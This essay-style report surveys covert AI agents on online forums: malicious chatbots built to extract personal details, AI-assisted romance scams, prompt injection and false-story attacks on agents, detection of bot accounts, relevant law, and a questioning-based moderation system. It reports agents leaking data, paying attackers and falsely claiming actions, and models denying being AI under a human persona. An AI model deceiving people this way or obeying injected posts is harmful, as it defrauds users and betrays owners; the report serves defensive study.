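Suppose Dana now works for somebody who steals beehives. In a thread about mites, she asks Tom how many hives he has. Over the next few weeks, she also learns which village he lives in, that his hives stand beside a lane, and that he will be away for most of August. Her employer steals the hives while he is away. Dana got the information by asking a few friendly questions, without having to change Tom's mind about anything.

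This is elicitation. Dana needs only an answer from Tom, and forum members routinely answer each other's questions. A seller or a propagandist would have to change what Tom wants or believes, which people often resist. Tom does have to believe that Dana is a fellow beekeeper, but he would assume that anyway on a beekeeping forum.

Dana could also target another AI agent, which may hold passwords or be able to run commands on its owner's computer.

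### Chatbots designed to collect personal details

The best experiment on people is by Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*. They randomly assigned 502 people to 12 chatbots, each pairing one of three openly available models with one of four sets of instructions. Participants could talk about whatever they liked, and thought the study was about their experience of using a chatbot until they learned its real purpose afterwards.

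| Chatbot | What it did | Personal information collected | Confirmed cases of false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Chatted, and rarely asked for anything personal | Almost none | 3 |
| Direct | Asked openly for personal details | The most | 16 |
| User-benefit | Answered the person's question, then asked | About as much as the direct one | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Also sympathised, told short stories about other people and promised confidentiality | Less than the direct one, but clearly more than the ordinary one | 4 |

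More than 90% of the people who talked to one of the three malicious chatbots disclosed personal information. The researchers offered other people a form that asked for personal details in return for a more personalised chat, and only 24% disclosed any. People most often told the chatbots their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health conditions and income.

People noticed the blunter approaches. One participant who used the direct chatbot wrote, "I felt like I was being interrogated", and about a third of the conversations with it showed signs of discomfort. The researchers found no such signs with the reciprocal chatbot, which people trusted about as much as the ordinary one.

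Many participants who felt pressed lied to protect themselves. For the last column of the table, Zhan and colleagues compared what a sample of 140 participants had told the chatbot with their records on the recruitment site. An invented name counted the same as a real one, so the totals for the direct and user-benefit chatbots overstate what an operator would have learned. The reciprocal chatbot collected less information, but most of it was apparently true.

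These participants knew they were talking to an AI. They were also paid, and each had completed at least 500 tasks on the recruitment site, so answering a stranger's questions was routine for them. Forum members might be more careful in a public thread, or less careful with someone they take for another beekeeper. Dana may not need to ask for some details, because the Zurich experiment used software to guess people's age, location and politics from their old posts.

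### Romance scams

In a romance-baiting scam, a scammer builds a friendship or romance with a stranger over weeks or months, then steers them toward a fake investment site. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed five victims and 145 insiders from the compounds in Southeast Asia where much of this work is done. Most of the insiders were low-level workers, and traffickers had forced many of them into the job.

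In one scam division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked only on finding targets and winning their trust. This work is mostly scripted text conversation, which a language model could plausibly take over. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onward said they used ChatGPT every day, to translate messages, improve their tone or draft replies. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Insiders said this was because trafficked workers still cost less than a model, and because the syndicates left the final step, getting the money, to senior staff.

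The researchers then tested whether an AI could win trust as well as a person could. For a week, 22 volunteers each exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners they believed were human. One was an AI agent that added typing errors and delays. The other was a person from the researchers' university with six hours of training. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded ten volunteers (46%) and the human persuaded four (18%). Volunteers also reported trusting the AI more.

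This evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. A gap of six people could be partly luck, and the two partners recommended different apps for different reasons. The human partners chatted as part of their ordinary jobs, while a real scammer has months of practice and may face violence for missing a quota. The volunteers had also agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, whereas many real targets never answer the first message. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending someone your savings.

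The experiment does show that an AI can pass for a friend for a week. Some volunteers had doubts, but nearly all of them accepted the agent's excuses. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, though some volunteers may have had suspicions they never voiced.

### Lonely men, fraud victims and officials

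OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes two scams, very likely from Cambodia, that combined AI with older methods. In "Date Bait", advertisements for a fake dating service led Indonesian men to an AI chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot sent them to Telegram, where scammers used both human and automated replies to get increasingly large payments for made-up tasks. The scammers' messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and made thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this.

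"False Witness" targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. Its operators offered to recover the money for a fee, posing as law firms and in one case as the FBI's complaint centre. They mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages and make them sound like a lawyer's. Recovery scams cost Americans an estimated $1.4 billion in 2025, according to the security association ASIS International.

In the case closest to pure elicitation, which involved no theft of money, accounts that probably belonged to people in China used ChatGPT to draft emails to state-level US officials and policy analysts. The drafts offered well-paid consulting work for a firm called Nimbus Hub, flattered the recipients and tried to move them quickly to a video call. OpenAI thought this resembled the way foreign intelligence services recruit sources. It found no evidence that anyone replied, and couldn't establish whether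 the emails had been sent.

People directed the work in all three cases, and only the receptionist chatbot came close to being an AI agent in the sense used here. Scammers have automated parts of these conversations, but nobody has documented an agent carrying out the whole job on a public forum.

### When a post works as a command

An agent can reveal information without anyone winning its trust. The model behind Dana receives her operator's instructions together with the newest threads. It has no fully reliable way to tell those instructions from a sentence in a stranger's post, so it may do what the stranger wrote. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The "Hello all!" campaign on Moltbook used it to collect upvotes, but an attacker can also use it to ask for a password.

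An agent that can only post has little information to give away. Simon Willison calls the dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. Many Moltbook agents have all three, since OpenClaw can read files on the owner's machine, install add-on skills and run commands. Owners can avoid this combination by keeping keys and private files away from any agent that reads a public forum. Requiring a person to approve each command also helps.

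Moltbook has many posts written to exploit such agents. Those that *When Agents Talk* classed as malicious included attempts to collect credentials, commands for the owner's computer, advice to send internet traffic through outside servers, and invitations to install untrusted skills. Many appeared in ordinary discussions of agent tools, where technical instructions wouldn't look out of place. The study did not track what agents did after reading the posts, so it can't show how many keys or files anyone obtained.

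### Agents that act on a false story

Agents can also fall for the kind of lie that works on people. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models control of simulated payment, shopping and messaging apps belonging to an imaginary user. Another model, GPT-5.4, then contacted the agent, posing as, for example, a relative with an urgent bill, and asked for money or information. An attack counted as successful if the agent made any unauthorised payment or leaked sensitive information.

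In the 160 Chinese-language tasks, attacks succeeded 16.9% of the time against GPT-6 and 84.3% of the time against Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. The average loss per task was 67 yuan for GPT-6 and 3,536 yuan for Qwen3-8B. In English, where the researchers did not test GPT-6, success rates ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%.

The agents rarely checked what they heard. Even the most careful agent, DeepSeek-v4, verified only 31.6% of the claims it could have checked, and attacks on it still succeeded 75% of the time. Checking didn't always help, because in the hardest tasks an accomplice answered the agent's enquiry and confirmed the attacker's story. Some agents also claimed to have done things they had not, such as calling the police.

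A safety instruction from the owner cut the attack's success rate against GPT-5.4 from 18.1% to 0.6%. With that instruction still in place, the rate was 45% when the attacker combined the false story with prompt injection. Adding injected commands lowered the success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 from 35% to 15.6%, perhaps because an obvious command made the attack easier to detect. These results fit He et al.'s conclusion that resisting lies and resisting injected commands are separate abilities.

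The attackers in this test messaged the agent privately and pressured it over many turns. An attacker who posts on a forum normally has less time to influence any one agent, but can reach thousands of them.

### What the fraud figures count

The FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) puts reported losses from scams that began on social media at $2.1 billion for 2025, about eight times the 2020 figure. Investment scams accounted for $1.1 billion of this and romance scams for $298 million. These figures do not separate scams that used AI from those that didn't, and they include many cases that have little to do with elicitation, such as those in which people ordered clothes from an advertisement and never received them.

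The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) covers internet crime whether or not it began on social media, so its figures can't be added to the FTC's. It is the first of the FBI's annual reports to count complaints that mention AI. The AI figures in the table come from PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*.

| Type of crime | All reported losses, 2025 | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
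|---|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email fraud | $3 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |

The FBI applies the AI label in the last column only when the victim mentions AI, so the column does not measure how much fraud involves AI. A victim who has spent months talking to a convincing persona may not know that a model wrote the messages. If the compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied are typical, AI is involved in far more than 2% of romance fraud. But some complaints may mention AI only because the scammer advertised a fake "AI trading" scheme. Even a correct label wouldn't show whether the victim would have lost the money without AI, since these scams were already flourishing when people wrote every message.

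Fraud is the easiest of these harms to measure in money. Someone who sent 40,000 dollars to a fake investment site has a bank record of the transfer. We can only estimate the loss from a disguised advertisement, and nobody knows how to put a dollar value on a changed political opinion.

The reported losses include only money. If Tom tells Dana about an illness and she passes it to an insurer, he may pay more for years without learning why. If she only keeps his address, he has lost some privacy but no money, and no official figure will include him. Victims of romance scams also lose somebody they thought cared about them. The FTC also says that most scams are never reported, so even the financial total is too low.

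### Why one message gives so little away

An honest beekeeper might ask any of Dana's questions, whereas a disguised advertisement eventually has to name the product and a propagandist has to take a side.

Suppose one in 1,000 curious members is a thief, and that a thief is three times as likely as an honest member to ask each of four questions: how many hives, which village, how close to a road, and when the owner is away. After one question, the chance that Dana is a thief is 0.3%. After all four, it is about 7.5%, if the questions are independent. Reading the whole conversation helps a lot, but a moderator who banned everyone who asked all four would still ban about twelve honest members for every thief.

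Romance scams present the same difficulty. Gressel and colleagues had a model write 250 week-long conversations in which a scammer wins a victim's trust, then ran them through three commercial content filters. None of the filters correctly identified any of the scams. When a filter flagged something, it did so for the wrong reason, such as classifying an affectionate joke as harassment. One of the filters, Meta's Llama Guard 3, caught 97.6% of simulated tax scams, which rely on threats and urgency. The romance conversations ended before anyone asked for money, so individual messages contained little for a filter to flag.

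Researchers need labelled conversations to build better detectors of attempts to extract information, but real ones are private. *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) presents SE-VSim, a dataset of 1,350 simulated chats in the style of LinkedIn messages. In each, one language model plays a recruiter, a journalist or a representative of a funding agency, and another plays the person they contact. In 900 of the chats, the first model has secret instructions to obtain personal details, financial information or intellectual property. In the other 450, it plays the same kind of role without that aim. Al-Lawati and colleagues used the dataset to test their own detector.

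Simulated targets with agreeable or conscientious personalities gave away more information than the others. This fits earlier research on people, but it is weak evidence about them because the targets were models acting out personality descriptions. The human reviewers' labels are more useful. They record whether each malicious chat succeeded, failed or partly succeeded, for instance by winning the target's trust without yet getting the information.

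Attackers who failed kept repeating obvious requests, which made them easier to detect than those who partly succeeded. A general-purpose model that had seen one malicious and one harmless example classified 67% of chats correctly. A system that separately examined the target's personality, the attacker's tactics and the information exchanged reached 81%. But Kumarage and colleagues gave this system the target's personality in advance, which a platform normally wouldn't know.

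### Fraud and privacy law

In the United States, a scammer who lies online to get somebody's money commits wire fraud, a federal crime, whether a person or a program writes the messages. Posing as the FBI or a real law firm, as the operators of False Witness did, also breaks an FTC rule against impersonating government agencies and businesses. But Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 0.05% of romance-baiting scammers are caught.

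Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, so it may not cover an agent that collects home addresses or medical histories for some other purpose. California's bot law doesn't cover this. The United States has no general federal privacy law, but the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers about their data, and many states require larger businesses to disclose what they collect and why. A narrow federal law, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, forbids using false pretences to obtain somebody's bank records.

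The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is broader. It requires an organisation that collects personal data to have a legal basis for doing so and, normally, to tell people who it is and what it will use the data for. Brightwell Backup, the invented company whose AI helper noted when each person's subscription to a rival product ran out, would probably break the GDPR even though it openly labelled the helper as an AI. The GDPR also gives extra protection to information about health.

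When the target is an agent, the main American law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers breaking into computers. It clearly applies to someone who uses a stolen key to get into an account. It is less settled whether it applies to someone whose forum post gets an agent to run a harmful command, because the agent had its owner's permission to use the computer. But the Act also forbids deliberately damaging a computer by sending it a command, and prosecutors could argue that such a post does this.

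The agent's owner may have legal duties too. If a company's agent gives away customers' details, the company can be liable under the GDPR for poor security, and it generally has 72 hours after discovering the leak to notify the regulator.

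## Detection from posts, accounts and coordination

A moderator who is suspicious of Dana can't see her instructions, but can read her posts, check when she wrote them and see whom she replies to. The platform also has data such as the network address she logs in from. Both have to infer her aim from her behaviour, and some aims are much easier to infer than others.

### Whether readers can tell

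People now do about as well as chance at recognising an AI in conversation. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), 786 people worked in groups of three over text chat. Some groups included one or two AI agents. Afterwards, each person labelled both teammates as human or AI, or said they weren't sure. They labelled 217 of 685 AI teammates as AI (32%), but also 245 of 887 humans (28%), so the label was only weak evidence that a teammate was an AI. The researchers found no subgroup of participants who did reliably better.

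Those people had only one conversation to go on, whereas forum members can watch an account for weeks. The University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us* describes an earlier experiment that came closer to this, with three four-day rounds of political discussion between people and AI accounts on a private version of the social network Mastodon. People were wrong about which accounts were AI 58% of the time, and language models have improved a great deal since then.

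Readers also rely on clues that an operator can remove. Participants in *When Detection Fails* expected AI-written tweets to be formal, neutral, grammatical and generic, with too many emojis and hashtags. They found it harder to spot tweets from models given extra training to sound like social media users. Readers who rely on these clues could also mistake the work of a person who writes carefully in a second language for AI-written text.

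Groups may be better than individuals at detecting AI-generated media. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) studies r/RealOrAI, a Reddit community whose members examine suspect media together. However, judging a picture is a different task from judging an account.

Readers have a better chance of noticing an account's purpose than of telling whether a machine writes its posts. The member who exposed the account praising a skin spray didn't have to prove that a machine wrote its posts, because the account had posted similar praise in other communities. Spam is even easier to notice when it is unrelated to the discussion, such as an advertisement for a phone case in a thread about bees. But most shoppers in the bookshop experiment missed a sales pitch made in a single conversation. Within a single thread, covert political persuasion also looks like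 ordinary opinion, and a question meant to extract information looks like curiosity.

### Detectors of machine-written text

Software can find patterns that readers miss. Language models tend to choose likely words, so many detectors measure how predictable a text is to another language model. A forum post may be only a sentence or two long, which gives these detectors little to measure.

Text from current models still differs from human writing. *AI-generated language remains systematically distinguishable from human communication* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) tested nine publicly downloadable models on posts in the style of three social media platforms. Even the most successfully adjusted models remained distinguishable from people. Futurism's *Tongue Tied*, which covered an earlier version of the study, reported detection accuracy between 70% and 80%.

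That is too low to judge one post but may be enough to judge an account. Suppose a detector is right about 75% of posts by people and 75% of posts by machines, and a moderator acts only when the detector flags at least 11 of an account's 20 posts. The moderator would then catch 98.6% of AI accounts and wrongly accuse 0.4% of people. These rates assume that the detector's mistakes are independent, which they won't be, since somebody who runs every post through a translation program may get flagged every time. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) uses a more refined version of this idea, running two detectors on all of a user's tweets and combining the average score, the spread, the extremes and the share of tweets above a threshold.

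Researchers can also train detectors on better imitations. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) had models imitate real users, including their opinions, interactions and writing style, and trained classifiers on the results. The classifiers detected AI-run accounts with high accuracy in real data they had not seen before.

Even a perfect detector of this kind would not reveal any of the four aims. It would flag the harmless tourist office and miss a marketer who types fake praise by hand. Proof that an AI writes Dana's posts would show that her beekeeping stories are invented, but not whether she is there to sell a monitor, oppose a pesticide rule or find out when Tom is on holiday.

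### A test built to favour the detector

A detector could instead look for the aim itself. Srivastav and colleagues tested this on their ten hidden intentions, some of which correspond to covert promotion and narrative pushing, but none to spam or elicitation.

Researchers set up two small language models to insert a hidden intention whenever a certain subject came up, then collected 400 answers for each intention, half with it and half without. The test was easier than detection in real life because the manipulation was obvious and appeared within a single answer, and the researchers knew which answers contained it.

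Conventional classifiers, which learn from labelled examples, performed poorly when the same manipulation appeared in a context absent from their training data. Their F1 score then fell below 0.15 for several intentions. They also flagged harmless answers that shared only vocabulary or style with manipulative ones.

Language models did better as judges, especially when the researchers told them which intention to look for. A moderator usually doesn't know the intention in advance. The table gives average results across all ten intentions. Its last column applies the error rates to a platform where 1% of answers are manipulative.

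| Judge | What the researchers told it to look for | Manipulative answers missed | Harmless answers flagged | Share of flags that would be right at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | The specific intention | 12% | 10% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | Any manipulation | 20% | 19% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Any manipulation | 27% | 10% | 7% |
| o3 | Any manipulation | 52% | 3% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Any manipulation | 2% | 66% | 1% |

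Most flags would be false alarms, as on the imagined forum with few covert agents. If 100 of 10,000 answers were manipulative, the judge o3 would find 48 of them but also flag 297 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only 48 of its 345 flags would be right. For half its flags to be right, a judge that caught 80% of the manipulative answers could flag no more than about one in 120 harmless ones.

Detection is hard partly because the judge doesn't know what to look for, but giving it a list of possible intentions doesn't solve this. When Srivastav and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the definitions of all ten intentions, it missed 18% of manipulative answers and flagged 21% of harmless ones. Reasoning didn't reliably help either. QwQ-32B, one model whose reasoning the researchers could read, often used it to explain manipulation away.

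Srivastav and colleagues conclude that more capable models don't close the gap. Their evidence is fairly thin, since it comes mainly from comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-4.1, and stronger models have appeared since. A platform can also use a judge to choose which accounts to examine rather than which to ban. At two minutes per flag, a moderator would need eleven and a half hours to check o3's 345 flags and would find 48 real cases.

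### Signals from accounts and networks

A moderator who looks at an account's whole history, or at several accounts together, can see patterns that no single post contains, although each pattern also has an innocent explanation.

| What an observer may notice | Aim it can point to | Innocent explanation | How a language model can disguise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same link in many threads | Spam, or promotion if the link is relevant | A member is sharing a useful guide | It writes a new, relevant reply around each link |
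| One brand in many buying threads | Covert promotion | An enthusiast loves the product | It adds months of posts about other things |
| Several accounts supporting each other | Usually narrative pushing | Friends or campaigners agree | It gives each account its own voice and opinions |
| The same personal questions to many members | Elicitation | A newcomer is curious | It works each question into the conversation |
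| Posts at regular intervals | None, only automation | Somebody uses a scheduling tool | It isn't needed, since a simple script can vary the timing |

Evidence from accounts can be hard to interpret even when the data are good. Vijeh, in *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?*, analysed 51,129 comments from six Reddit communities about knives. For one brand, 5% of the accounts wrote 31% of the mentions in threads where people asked what to buy, compared with about 8% expected by chance. Those accounts could belong to fans or to a patient marketer. The concentration suggests promotion, but the accounts were on average four and a half years old and had posted in 66 communities, much like a comparison group. Vijeh concludes that the data show that the mentions were concentrated but do not show who, if anyone, paid for them.

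Coordination is easier to detect than a single hidden seller because unrelated people rarely act together by accident. Suppose a forum has 200 threads a month, and ten accounts each comment in 20 of them at random. Any two accounts would meet in two threads on average, but the chance of even one thread containing all ten is about one in 50 million. If all ten appear in five threads about pesticide limits, we can rule out luck, but they might be ten real fruit growers with a shared interest. An investigator therefore has to look for something that an interest in pesticides wouldn't explain, such as ten accounts created on the same day or an obscure link that they all post within minutes of each other.

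Language models let bot networks avoid the copied sentences that used to expose them, but don't automatically give them a believable pattern of relationships. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (Bu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-run bots can behave realistically in each exchange while their network doesn't look human, so software that examines the connections can catch them. But when the researchers gave bots a way to imitate human networks, both text-based and network-based detectors did much worse.

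Operators can also stop their accounts from interacting with each other. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), a report for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, includes an analysis by the detection company Cyabra that compared fake accounts from 2018–2023 with newer ones. The older accounts mostly promoted each other, like the campaign agents in the simulated network. The newer ones comment beneath posts by journalists and influencers, use fewer hashtags and match the tone of the discussion. The newer accounts no longer form an obvious cluster, but an investigator can still notice that they keep choosing the same targets.

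Cyabra judged that 22% of 3,622 profiles discussing a Russian drone incursion into Poland in September 2025 were inauthentic. Cyabra sells this kind of analysis, and its report gives no error rate for the method, so the figure is hard to assess.

### Buying fake engagement to test the platforms

The rest of that report describes an experiment in which the researchers paid for fake activity themselves, so they knew which activity was fake. Between September and November 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues published 126 non-political posts from 28 fake accounts on seven platforms. They then bought likes, comments, shares, views and followers from ten commercial providers and identified 30,011 accounts that delivered them.

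| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement still online after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |

The report gives two different figures for TikTok. On average, the platforms removed just over half of the fake accounts, up from 13% in 2024. VKontakte, a Russian social network, deleted nearly all the fake accounts but left 70% of their engagement in place.

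When the researchers reported a sample of the surviving accounts, no platform removed more than a quarter of them within five days, and X removed only 2.5%. This is worrying if detection is left to readers, though the sample may have contained the hardest cases, because the platforms had already had five weeks to remove the others.

The test is much more informative about the votes and praise that an operator might buy for Dana than about Dana herself. These accounts delivered likes and comments in bulk, a crude and familiar pattern. Platforms that miss it will probably find a careful conversational agent even harder to detect, unless they miss it because they consider fake likes on an obscure post a low priority.

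The researchers also bought the same amount of engagement for AI-generated and handmade posts. It arrived faster for the AI-generated posts on X and Instagram but more slowly on Facebook, YouTube and VKontakte. The researchers interpret the slower delivery as a sign that those three platforms recognise AI-generated manipulation better. This is weak evidence, because sellers deliver at different speeds for many reasons.

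A fake account to replace a banned one cost about 1.3 euro cents on X and 8.6 cents on Facebook. At those prices, each platform would have to ban accounts very quickly for the cost to matter to an operator.

### Reddit's checks in 2026

Reddit uses language models to look for planted marketing. The company says the models examine signals from the moment somebody creates an account and can catch subtle, coordinated hype that its older systems missed. Reddit reports that users saw 20% less spam in the first quarter of 2026. The Star says this is a comparison with the same period a year earlier, while Engadget says it is with the previous three months. The figure can't include spam that Reddit failed to recognise. Volunteer moderators made more than 52% of all removals in the second half of 2025.

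In March 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that the company would ask some accounts to prove that a person was behind them. This applies only to accounts that already look automated, according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). Their users can verify with a passkey, a login method that requires a physical action such as touching a fingerprint reader. Reddit is also considering services such as World ID, which confirms that someone is a distinct individual without giving Reddit their name. Reddit would use government identity checks only where the law requires them. It may restrict accounts that fail verification, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*.

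A passkey would do little to stop Dana. Her operator can touch the fingerprint reader and then let the agent carry on. The operator can do the same for the nine other accounts, because a passkey doesn't show that each account belongs to a different person. Novaknown argues that the Zurich accounts would also have passed, because a researcher was behind each one. A service that allows each person only one account would be a greater obstacle to a network, but it wouldn't stop a single agent with a willing owner.

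Reddit doesn't forbid AI-written text across the site, though individual communities can. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, called AI-assisted writing annoying but part of how people will communicate. The policy therefore aims to establish that a person is behind each account. It doesn't try to establish whether that person wrote the posts or has a hidden interest. It does more against spam than against product promotion, political persuasion or the extraction of information, because spam needs many cheap accounts.

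Some users worried that real people would be mistaken for bots. One told Reddit's community that Instagram had wrongly classed her account as automated and that sending videos of herself had not restored it. Reddit plans to treat comments that accuse an account of being a bot as a signal, which could let people use false accusations to harass members they disagree with. PPC Land notes that Huffman's announcement didn't describe specific safeguards against this.

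Reddit also makes outside detection harder by letting users hide their posting history from their profiles. In January 2025, moderators reported that bot farms were exploiting this. Reddit's own systems still have access to the history, but a volunteer who wants to check whether Dana praises the same monitor everywhere may find no posts on her profile.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

If the company that hosts Dana's model found the right record in its logs, it could identify her operator and her aim. To find such records, Chocron and colleagues propose planting distinctive content for a suspect agent and then searching the logs for it. An authorised body, such as a platform's abuse team or the police, would plant the content and note when the agent responded, so that the companies had to search only a narrow time window.

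The researchers call the planted content a canary. If the operator isn't trying to evade detection, a unique string such as the reference code "RMA-7T4Q19" in a support message is enough. A careful operator could have software paraphrase every post before it reaches the model, which would remove the code.

For that case, Chocron and colleagues propose canaries that depend on meaning instead of exact words. A moderator might ask Dana for advice about bees on a canal barge whose owner is allergic to clover honey. The operator's software can reword the question, but if it removes the barge and the allergy, Dana's answer won't make sense. In the researchers' tests, exact strings identified agents almost perfectly when nobody tried to hide them, and canaries based on meaning withstood attempts to disguise them.

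In a public thread, other people may paste the question into a chatbot or have their own agents read it, so one match may point to an innocent account. Repeating the test with different questions, and checking that the same account received each one just before Dana replied, should narrow the list.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows why such a link would be useful. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack but could not tell from the traffic that the agents belonged to OpenAI. That became clear only when the two companies connected their separate investigations.

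Tracing could help with any of the four aims, but it depends on the company keeping logs, answering the request and handling the data responsibly. It also requires that somebody already suspects the agent, and it doesn't work against operators who host their own models.

### Europe's duty to disclose AI

A law can also require operators to reveal part of what detectors look for. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. People must be told clearly, no later than the first interaction. The rule does not apply where the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person, or to some systems that the law authorises for fighting crime. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems and gave providers of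 existing generative systems a few more months to put machine-readable marks on the systems' output, but they did not postpone the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI.

Dana's operator probably counts as a provider if it built the agent and runs it under its own name, even if another company supplies the language model. Her beekeeping persona would then break the rule, and the fine could be up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Responsibility is less clear when an operator uses a ready-made agent and tells it to claim to be human.

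Whoever uses the system has a separate duty covering AI-written text published to inform the public about matters of public interest. The duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. An operator who glances at each of Dana's posts about pesticide limits might try to claim that exemption.

None of these disclosure duties requires an operator to name a sponsor or explain an aim, so the stadium account and Brightwell Backup's helper already comply. The Act does ban some manipulative AI where the deception is likely to cause significant harm. But Srivastav and colleagues point out that a ban on covert manipulation assumes somebody can detect it.

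## Finding a hidden aim by questioning the agent

On a platform where every member is an AI agent, a moderator can question Dana as well as watch her, and can expect an answer. Al-Lawati and colleagues drew up their list of five aims for Bot-Mod, a system that questions an agent and estimates its aim from how it answers.

### Asking directly

Asking an agent "Are you here to sell something?" may not reveal its aim, because an operator can tell it to deny it. Several studies have tried the simpler question of whether the speaker is an AI. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) put this question to six models in text. Most nearly always admitted to being an AI when instructed to be a helpful assistant. Giving them a human name and age cut the disclosure rate to under 50% for most models, and an instruction never to say they were an AI cut it to below 1.5% for all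 six. When a rule to always disclose was added to that instruction, the rate was still below 25%.

Gressel and colleagues gave three commercial models the instructions from their romance-scam experiment and asked each model five such questions, 20 times each. The models kept up the human persona in all 300 answers.

A model may also not mention that it is an AI even when nobody has told it to lie. When models in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) explained where their expertise came from, they mentioned being an AI in more than 99% of answers without a persona, but in only 36.2% when playing a professional such as a neurosurgeon or financial adviser.

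These studies asked agents about their identity rather than their aims, but an operator can use one sentence to forbid an agent from admitting either. Bot-Mod therefore compares how likely the agent would be to give its answer under each of the five aims, which doesn't require the agent to tell the truth.

### A first estimate from the post

Bot-Mod uses its own language model as the moderator. In the main tests, this was Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download. The model first reads the post and the name of the community, then chooses one of the five aims as a label. The software records the probability that the model gave to each label.

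These probabilities are much too confident, so the software divides their logarithms by 7.86. If the model rated organic contribution 99 times as likely as promotion, the adjusted ratio would be about 1.8. The software then mixes in an equal share for each aim, so that each starts with a probability of at least 2%. Al-Lawati and colleagues chose 7.86 because it best fitted the true aims of a separate set of training agents.

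### Three kinds of question

The moderator next opens a separate session with the agent, tells it that it is under review and shows it its own post. It then asks up to three questions, each based on a technique for interviewing people:

1. An unexpected question about process. Dana might have to explain how she chose this thread and what she did next.
2. A request for details that somebody could check, such as the links she has shared and the threads where she posted them.
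3. A confident claim for her to correct. The moderator says it is fairly sure that she is there to serve a goal outside the conversation, and asks where it has gone wrong.

The third is the Scharff technique, named after a German interrogator in the Second World War who got prisoners to talk by seeming to already know the answers.

The software picks one of four wordings for each question at random, so an operator can't rely on preparing for one exact sentence. But the paper lists all twelve wordings, so a determined operator could prepare for every one.

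### How an answer changes the estimate

Suppose again that Dana works for the pesticide lobby, and that she has posted a balanced-sounding comment about limits on spraying. The moderator asks how she chose the thread. Dana replies that she looks for discussions where people may not have heard what the rules would do to small farms.

Bot-Mod runs its model five times, each time telling the model that it is an agent with a different one of the five aims. It then measures how probable Dana's exact words would be as the model's own reply, rather than asking the model for an opinion of them. It can do this because language models assign a probability to each token, which is a word or part of a word. Dana's answer should be more probable when the model is playing an agent with a political aim than when it is playing an ordinary participant.

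The software then updates its estimate with this formula:

**Pₖ(t) ∝ Pₖ₋₁(t) × exp(β × [Lₖ(t) − μ(t)])**

- *t* is one of the five aims.
- *k* is the number of the answer, so *k* = 1 for the first.
- Pₖ₋₁(t) is the probability of that aim before the answer, and Pₖ(t) is the probability after it.
- Lₖ(t) is the average logarithm of the probability per token of the answer, if the agent had aim *t*.
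- μ(t) is the average score that answers to this kind of question got under the same aim in the training data.
- β is the weight given to an answer, which is 15.4.
- exp is the exponential function, and ∝ means that the software finally rescales the five results so that they add up to 1.

Subtracting μ(t) matters because almost any answer may score higher when the model plays one role than when it plays another. The difference, called the centred score, shows whether this answer fits the aim better than answers usually do.

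The weight keeps one long answer from deciding the result. If every token of a 150-token answer counted in full, an average advantage of 0.05 per token would make an aim about 1,800 times as likely relative to one with a score of zero. With a weight of 15.4, the whole answer counts as about 15 tokens, and the same advantage makes the aim only 2.16 times as likely.

The table works through one update for Dana. The starting probabilities and the scores are invented, but the weight is the real one.

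| Aim | Before | Centred score | Multiply by | Result | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic contribution | 0.60 | −0.03 | 0.63 | 0.378 | 0.40 |
| Covert promotion | 0.15 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.150 | 0.16 |
| Narrative pushing | 0.15 | +0.05 | 2.16 | 0.324 | 0.34 |
| Elicitation | 0.05 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.050 | 0.05 |
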